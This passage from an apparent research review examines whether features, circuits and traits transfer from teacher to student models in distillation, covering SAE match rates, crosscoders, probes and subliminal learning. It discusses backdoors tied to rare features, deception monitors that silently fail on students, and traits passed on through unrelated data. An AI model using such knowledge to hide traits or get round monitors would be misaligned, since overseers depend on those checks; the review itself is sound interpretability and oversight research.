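A match rate is an average over many features, and common features are much more likely to match than rare ones. Peng and colleagues found that more prevalent SAE features were more likely to reappear in larger dictionaries and in dictionaries trained on other data. Paulo and Belrose found a similar pattern across seeds, although a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than the latents shared by every SAE.

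The average match rate can be misleading. For example, if 76% of 900 common features and 16% of 100 rare ones had matches, the overall rate would be 70%, more than four times the rate for the rare features.

An overseer may care most about rare features. A backdoor, for example, might depend on a feature that is active only when a particular phrase appears. Other important features may be specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political differences between models, but the copyright refusal latent in GPT-OSS-20B surprised them. They also found that such differences are easy to miss, since latents for narrower Chinese political positions, such as the one on Taiwan, did not appear in every training run. In tests on artificial data, all their crosscoders learned the features exclusive to one model later than the shared ones. The methods that produce evidence of sharing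 are thus better at finding shared features than exclusive ones.

The third premise has some support, because a concept can be rare in a sample of text without being peculiar to one model. People often write about lying and cruelty, so representing them is useful to any capable language model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's directions for sycophancy, evil behaviour and hallucination transferred from Llama to Qwen, yet none had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the crosscoder's 131,072 latents. The match rate for latents may therefore be a poor estimate of the match rate for directions like these, and could be too low as easily as too high. The premise is plausible for deception in general but much weaker for a particular model's way of deceiving.

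### The same feature in a different role

Ognev and colleagues give the clearest evidence that models can share a feature but use it differently. They scored how clearly a description identified the inputs that activated each latent, and these scores had a correlation of 0.93 between models. They also scored whether changing the latent affected the output as its description implied, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.37. Some latents that detected particular tokens had no steering effect.

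Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly, then used it to predict whether *another* model would. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. Usama and Chang make the stronger claim that models share information about whether they will answer correctly but make little use of it.

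That conclusion is hard to extend to other features. The probe's advantage was only about three percentage points, and a model has no obvious need to predict its own success to choose an answer. A better test would remove a concept that the answer depends on, such as negation, from both models and compare the effects.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how these considerations combine. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a student encodes a certain concept in a form that a probe can read, which leaves out the fourth premise. All the numbers here are invented except the published match rates in the second table.

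The investigator starts from a match rate of 70% between the stable latents of two models, which gives odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The investigator divides these odds by 3 because the concept is rarer than most of those latents, then by 2 because the student is much smaller than its teacher.

Next, the investigator trains a probe on the student and finds that it detects the concept in new examples. Suppose that this happens 90% of the time when a student encodes the concept (the hit rate) and 30% of the time when it doesn't (the false-alarm rate). The update is

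$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}} = 0.39 \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} \approx 1.17.$$

| Step | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 2.33 | 70% |
| Rare concept | 0.78 | 44% |
| Smaller student | 0.39 | 28% |
| Probe finds the concept | 1.17 | 54% |

If the probe had failed, the probability would have dropped from 28% to about 5%.

A successful probe can still have a false-alarm rate of 30%, because it may be detecting something that accompanies the concept. Tsatsos's probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in a set written to sound harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. These rates can't go directly into the formula, because they are per prompt and the calculation needs a rate per model.

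A stricter test would use examples whose wording does not reveal the answer, and would require the probe to beat a classifier given only the text. If these changes cut the false-alarm rate to 5% without lowering the hit rate, a success would multiply the odds by 18 instead of 3. The probability would then be 88%, so the better test makes as much difference as both adjustments to the prior combined.

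### Choosing a reference class

The starting figure matters just as much. It depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases the investigator treats as comparable. The next table repeats the calculation with different starting figures, keeping the same adjustments and the original probe. The 93% figure comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which compares SAEs that have only 15 latents each and were trained on the same model with different seeds.

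| Reference class | Start | After adjustments | After the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 medium, different model seeds | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Latents in large SAEs for Llama 3 8B, different SAE seeds | 30% | 7% | 18% |
| Stable latents in two models (invented) | 70% | 28% | 54% |
| Latents in SAEs with 15 entries, different SAE seeds | 93% | 70% | 87% |

The same probe result leaves the investigator almost certain the concept is absent in the first case and fairly confident it is present in the last. None of the published figures is well suited to this purpose. The neuron figure is too low because many features have no neuron of their own. The two SAE figures compare dictionaries for the same model, so they measure the stability of the SAEs rather than what two models share.

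A good reference class would consist of concepts about as rare and specific as the one in question, in pairs of models with a similar relationship. If the class already consists of rare concepts, dividing the odds by 3 for rarity would count rarity twice. For a DeepSeek student built on Llama, the relevant cases for a probe from Llama are other models and their descendants. Tsatsos's four successes belong to that class, although three of the four original models were versions of Qwen2.5 and so are not independent. For a probe from R1, the relevant cases are teachers and students with different ancestors, and the four successes provide little evidence about those.

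### Where to look, and whether to look

An investigator can use even a rough prior to decide where to look. If the teacher has a direction for deception, the investigator can map it into the student and test it before trying anything else. If the guess is wrong, the investigator loses a little time. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend a similar approach for studying differences between models, using crosscoders to find candidates and then checking each one by other means.

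Relying on the prior instead of examining the student is much riskier. Suppose a developer moves 20 monitors from a teacher to its student without testing them, and each has an independent 90% chance of working. The chance that all 20 work is about 12%. A broken monitor may also go unnoticed, because it can raise no alerts even when the student misbehaves, which looks the same as a working monitor on a well-behaved student.

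Testing the student for a concept is often easy, since a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples. It is harder when the behaviour is so rare that nobody has examples of it, which is also when a prior based on common features is least reliable. An investigator who looks only for the teacher's concepts will miss any that are new in the student.

### A shared concept is not a shared goal

Knowing that a student has its teacher's concept of deception does not tell us whether the student will deceive, because a model needs some representation of deception to recognise a scam, to refuse to write one, or to carry one out.

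In the experiments with steered teachers, the students took up the teacher's steering vector for every trait tested, but how strongly the trait appeared in their behaviour varied. It appeared more strongly when adding the vector directly to a model was also effective. Finding the teacher's steering vector in a student is therefore not enough to predict how the student will act, and an overseer has to test that separately.

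## What comparisons of teachers and students have found

A student might have resembled its teacher just as much without distillation. A useful comparison therefore needs a control, such as the student before distillation or an identical network trained without the teacher. Several studies have compared teachers and students directly, but few have a good control.

### Features the student already had

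In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics problems with three teachers. One teacher, JustRL, was the student model after further reinforcement learning. The other two, Skywork and R1-7B, were related models with 7 billion parameters.

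For each teacher, they trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher. A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation for all three models, so it can't show which model a latent is active in. To get around this, Yu and colleagues fed the same student activation $h_s$ into both student encoders and left the teacher's activation $h_T$ as it was. Before the threshold that decides which latents are active, the latents then receive

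$$(W_B + W_O)\,h_s + W_T h_T + b,$$

where $W_B$, $W_O$ and $W_T$ are the encoders for the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher, and $b$ is an offset. They calculated this once with the old student's activation and once with the new student's. The teacher's term is the same both times, so any difference comes from the student. Reading each student through its own encoder would be unreliable. The two students' activations differed by only 7% to 12%, so training determined the sum of their encoders but left the difference close to its random starting value.

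After distillation, the student had neither gained nor lost any latent that was active at least ten times over 3 million tokens of text. Of the roughly 15,000 latents it used often, between 98.2% and 99.6% changed in frequency by less than 20%. Yu and colleagues also measured each model's share of a latent's decoder norms, which is a third if all three models use the latent equally. The Skywork teacher's share was more than half for 42 latents, and the R1-7B teacher's was more than half for 30. The student's average share for these latents was 0.19 both before and after distillation.

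| Teacher | Share of the accuracy gap that the student closed | Latents the teacher dominated | Latents the student acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL (1.5B) | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Skywork (7B) | 26% | 42 | 0 |
| R1-7B | 9% | 30 | 0 |

These results show that a large overlap existed before distillation and that very little transferred. They are weaker evidence that distillation can't transfer features, because the student learned most from JustRL, which had no latents of its own to transfer, and learned little of any kind from the two teachers that did. The latents those teachers dominated also had little to do with mathematical skill. They responded to things like titles of works, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts, and only a few concerned mathematical notation.

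The overlap is hard to generalise from because all the models belong to one family and a joint dictionary is biased towards shared latents. The crosscoders also explained about 81% of the variance in the student but only 76% to 77% in the 7B teachers, so they may have missed some of the teachers' features.

Distillation changed how often the student used certain shared latents. With JustRL as the teacher, the student used a latent for the word "Wait" 35% less often than before distillation, and a latent for "maybe" and "perhaps" 42% more often. The teacher used them 34% less often and 52% more often, respectively, than the original student did. Such words mark points where the model can continue, reconsider or try another approach.

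Yu and colleagues also tested whether changes of this kind affect performance. They fine-tuned another student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 704 of its teacher's correct solutions before on-policy distillation. With this fine-tuning, the student closed 46% of the accuracy gap instead of 30%, again without adding latents. They then calculated how the fine-tuning had changed the latents' activations and added those changes to a student that had skipped it. That student's accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the fine-tuned student's 21.9%. Applying the same changes to the wrong latents did not help. The test used only 100 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that a student can improve by using shared features differently.

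### Reasoning features in distilled models

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with the versions that DeepSeek had trained on examples prepared with R1. Most crosscoder latents were shared, but some were largely specific to the distilled models, including latents for noticing a possible mistake and for checking a calculation. The largest model seemed to have more of these latents.

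Adding the direction of one such latent made a distilled model deliberate at great length over "What is 5-1?", while adding another made it reach conclusions sooner. The latents therefore affect how the distilled models reason. It is less certain that the base models lack them, because Baek and Tegmark trained their crosscoder with a sparsity penalty that can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. They also removed latents at words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", which lowered the distilled model's score for the word but hardly changed the base model's. But they had chosen latents with longer directions in the distilled model, so removing them was bound to subtract more from that model.

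The two studies are compatible because they cover successive stages of the same model's training. The 1.5B distilled model in Baek and Tegmark's comparison is the one Yu and colleagues used as their student, so it had any reasoning features it gained from R1's examples before on-policy distillation began. Those examples were written by R1, while an on-policy student trains on text it wrote itself.

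Baek and Tegmark did not include the teacher, R1, in their comparison, so their results can't show whether the student's new features match R1's. The student might have copied R1's features, developed different features that produce similar text, or developed features that any training on long solutions would produce. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to include R1 and a copy of the base model trained on reasoning text from another source.

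### Students compared with undistilled networks

The clearest evidence that distillation makes features more alike comes from small image classifiers. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) compared 20 ResNet-152 teachers, 20 smaller ResNet-18 students and 20 ResNet-18 baselines trained only on the labels. They took the 50 main directions of variation in each network's second-to-last layer, grouped directions whose activations correlated across networks, and treated each group as one feature.

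The students shared 170 features with the teachers but only 132 with the baselines, even though the students and baselines had identical architectures. The baselines shared 96 features with the teachers. An average image activated about 71 features in the baselines, 60 in the students and 59 in the teachers. Kang and Kim conclude that the teachers' probabilities, often called dark knowledge, discourage the students from learning features that apply to only a few images.

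The higher overlap with the teachers is good evidence that distillation has an effect. The lower number of active features has another possible explanation, because Kang and Kim counted a feature as active if *any* of the 20 networks in a group used it. Students that all imitate a teacher may be more like one another, so the group could use fewer features in total even if each student used no fewer. The comparison also covers only the layer just before the output, where matching the teacher's probabilities constrains the student most.

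A result from Lanzillotta and colleagues makes it less likely that softer training targets would have had a similar effect without a teacher, at least for accuracy. With a tenth of the data from CIFAR-100, which Kang and Kim also used, distillation raised accuracy by 25.5 percentage points over training on labels. Label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability, raised it by only 0.4 points. The teacher's particular probabilities therefore matter, although this experiment did not compare features.

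For language models, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, measured which combinations of words affect the answer. In the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, the two words together have an effect that neither has alone. If $v$ is the model's score for the correct answer when it sees only certain words, the interaction between a set of words $S$ is

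$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S').$$

For example, suppose the score is 0 with neither word, 0.2 with "green", 0.3 with "hand" and 2 with both. The interaction is then 2 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5. An instruction with 13 words has 8,191 combinations of one or more words. Wang and colleagues selected the 10% with the strongest interactions in the teacher and in the student, and measured how many were the same. Unrelated models would overlap by about 10%.

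| Student and teacher | Overlap before distillation | Overlap after, across six methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B and 1.5B | 19.8% | 23.1% to 27.0% |
| OPT 1.3B and 13B | 22.0% | 21.5% to 26.5% |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | 21.4% | 21.6% to 31.6% |

Overlap usually rose modestly but remained far from complete. These figures compare distilled students with the original student, which had no further training. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned students without a teacher, but used them only to show that distilled students concentrate their interactions in fewer combinations. Some of the rise in overlap might therefore come from training on the instruction data rather than from the teacher.

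Interactions also measure behaviour, since researchers calculate them entirely from outputs. Networks A and B from the animal example would have identical interactions despite having different neurons.

### Circuits in a student with half the layers

DistilGPT2, a six-layer student of the twelve-layer GPT-2, allows a more direct test because researchers know several of GPT-2's circuits in detail. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied how both models continue a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, 4. They replaced the activations of one component at a time with averages from altered prompts and measured how much the model's preference for the right number fell. The table numbers layers and heads from zero, so 9.1 means head 1 in layer 9.

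| Role of the attention head | Teacher | Fall when removed | Student | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | 1.5 | 28% | none | |
| Detects numerals | 4.4 | 33% | 2.4 | 88% |
| Moves numerals to the final position | 7.11 | 42% | 3.11 | 73% |
| Helps find the next number | 9.1 | 35% | 4.1 | 78% |

The student kept three of the four heads but relied on each of them much more. One of its feedforward blocks seemed to combine the work of two teacher blocks. The student also had no counterpart to a teacher block that favoured the wrong answer. Haskins and Adams found similar reorganisation in DistilBERT and in a 4-billion-parameter student of Llama 3.1 8B.

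Much of this resemblance probably comes from copied weights. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, note that DistilGPT2 started with layers taken from GPT-2. In each of the three pairs of matching heads, both heads have the same number within their layers (4, 11 and 1). These numbers would be arbitrary in separately trained networks, and with 12 heads per layer, all three pairs would match by chance only once in 1,728 cases. The student's layers 2, 3 and 4 therefore very likely began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9. The head that the student "dropped" may have been in a layer that wasn't copied.

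Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested two other circuits. In the first task, the model reads text such as "Ann and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Ann". GPT-2 preferred the correct name 94.8% of the time, but DistilGPT2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-2 has name-mover heads that find the correct name and copy it, and no head in DistilGPT2 did this. DistilGPT2 may favour the name that appears twice, but the researchers did not test this.

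The second task is to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The student was nearly as accurate as its teacher, at 87.3% compared with 94.0%. The attention patterns of the student's head 4.1 and the teacher's head 9.1 had a correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as moving the mechanism into an earlier layer, but the same two heads matched in the number task, so inheritance is again a simpler explanation. But copying a layer does not guarantee that its heads keep their function, because two of GPT-2's name-mover heads are also in layer 9.

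The general similarity scores did not reveal the lost circuit. CKA between corresponding layers averaged 0.92. The score that Haskins and Adams proposed, which compares matched components' activations and their importance for a task, was also 0.92 on the names task. Yet their figures imply that the student preferred the wrong name on average. Someone who relied on either score would wrongly expect DistilGPT2 to choose the name the same way GPT-2 does.

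Neither study includes a six-layer model trained without the teacher. The closest control is a comparison between GPT-2 and DistilBERT. That pair scored 0.77 on the number task, while GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95. But DistilBERT has a different architecture that processes text in both directions, so the gap can't be attributed to distillation.

Students can miss parts of the teacher even in a much simpler setting. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distils a single feedforward layer into another of the same design. A student as wide as the teacher did not learn all of the teacher's neurons, and a narrower student matched fewer of them, and less exactly. A developer who needs the student to keep a particular mechanism can train for it directly, as *Circuit Distillation* (2025) does by matching selected heads in the student to heads in a known teacher circuit.

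### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a teacher model passes a trait to a student through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and coauthors told a teacher, for example, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and coauthors found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, but not when the teacher and student had independent starting weights.

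They explained this with a theorem about shared initialization, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. If the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs change by $J\Delta$. When the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference from those outputs, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

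$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about, and it moves towards that change whenever the change has any effect on the outputs. If the two models start from different weights, $J$ differs between them and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that shared initialization is necessary. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the numbers carry the trait through accidental connections in the weights, not through meaningful associations such as cats having nine lives. To test this, they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student before the experiment. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times in Llama 3.1 8B, as expected if accidental connections mattered.

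As in the earlier experiments with steered teachers, when a teacher's preference came from a steering vector, its student's activations matched that vector, most strongly at the layer where the researchers had added it. When the preference came from a written instruction, the student's activations showed no such match, even though its preference could be just as strong. Two students can therefore acquire the same trait but differ internally. Students of instructed teachers might still reproduce the instruction's internal effect on their teachers, but comparing their activations with a steering vector would not detect this.

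In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) showed that subliminal learning does not require a shared initialization. They trained students on number lists generated by teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favourite. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical gain in those cases.

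| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every condition succeeded far more often than chance. Shared initialization helped considerably in Pythia but gave no clear advantage among OLMo models trained on different data. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights with ordinary gradient descent, so it does not depend on LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

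On-policy distillation passed on the teacher's preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The signal is less hidden in this setting because, although the student's text never mentioned bears, the teacher's probabilities covered every possible next token, including "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison sharply reduced transfer, and eliminated nearly all of it between two sizes of Pythia.

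Number lists can also carry a signal as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues made new lists that matched the teacher's only in these frequencies. Between copies of the same model, the new lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A student may therefore need to share only a few of its teacher's associations between numbers and animals, rather than its features in general.

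Transfer is also a poor measure of similarity because it can depend on which model is the teacher. In the on-policy experiments, Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Similarity is the same whichever model teaches, so it can't explain this difference.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Relation between the models | Control | Result |
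|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Same family; one teacher is a retrained copy of the student | Student before distillation | Large prior overlap; no teacher latents acquired |
| Baek and Tegmark | Student and its base model; teacher absent | Base model | Mostly shared latents; some reasoning latents specific to the student |
| Kang and Kim | Small and large image classifiers | Same small network trained on labels | 170 features shared with the teachers, compared with 96 for the control |
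| Lanzillotta and colleagues | Students with the teacher's architecture or a smaller one | Same student trained on labels | Higher CKA for image classifiers, often lower for language models |
| Wang and colleagues | Small and large models from one family | Student before distillation | Modest rise in shared word interactions |
| Haskins and Adams | Main student began with copied teacher layers | One mismatched pair | Some components kept, others merged or missing |
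| Faumi and Sumanathilaka | Student began with copied teacher layers | No undistilled student | One circuit kept, another lost |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | Single layers of the same design | No undistilled layer | Some teacher neurons missing even at equal width |
| Hadley and Gultepe | Same starting model | Student before training | Trait transferred; internal match only with steered teachers |
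| Tang and colleagues | From identical models to different architectures | Students of teachers without the trait | Transfer in every condition, often much weaker between different models |
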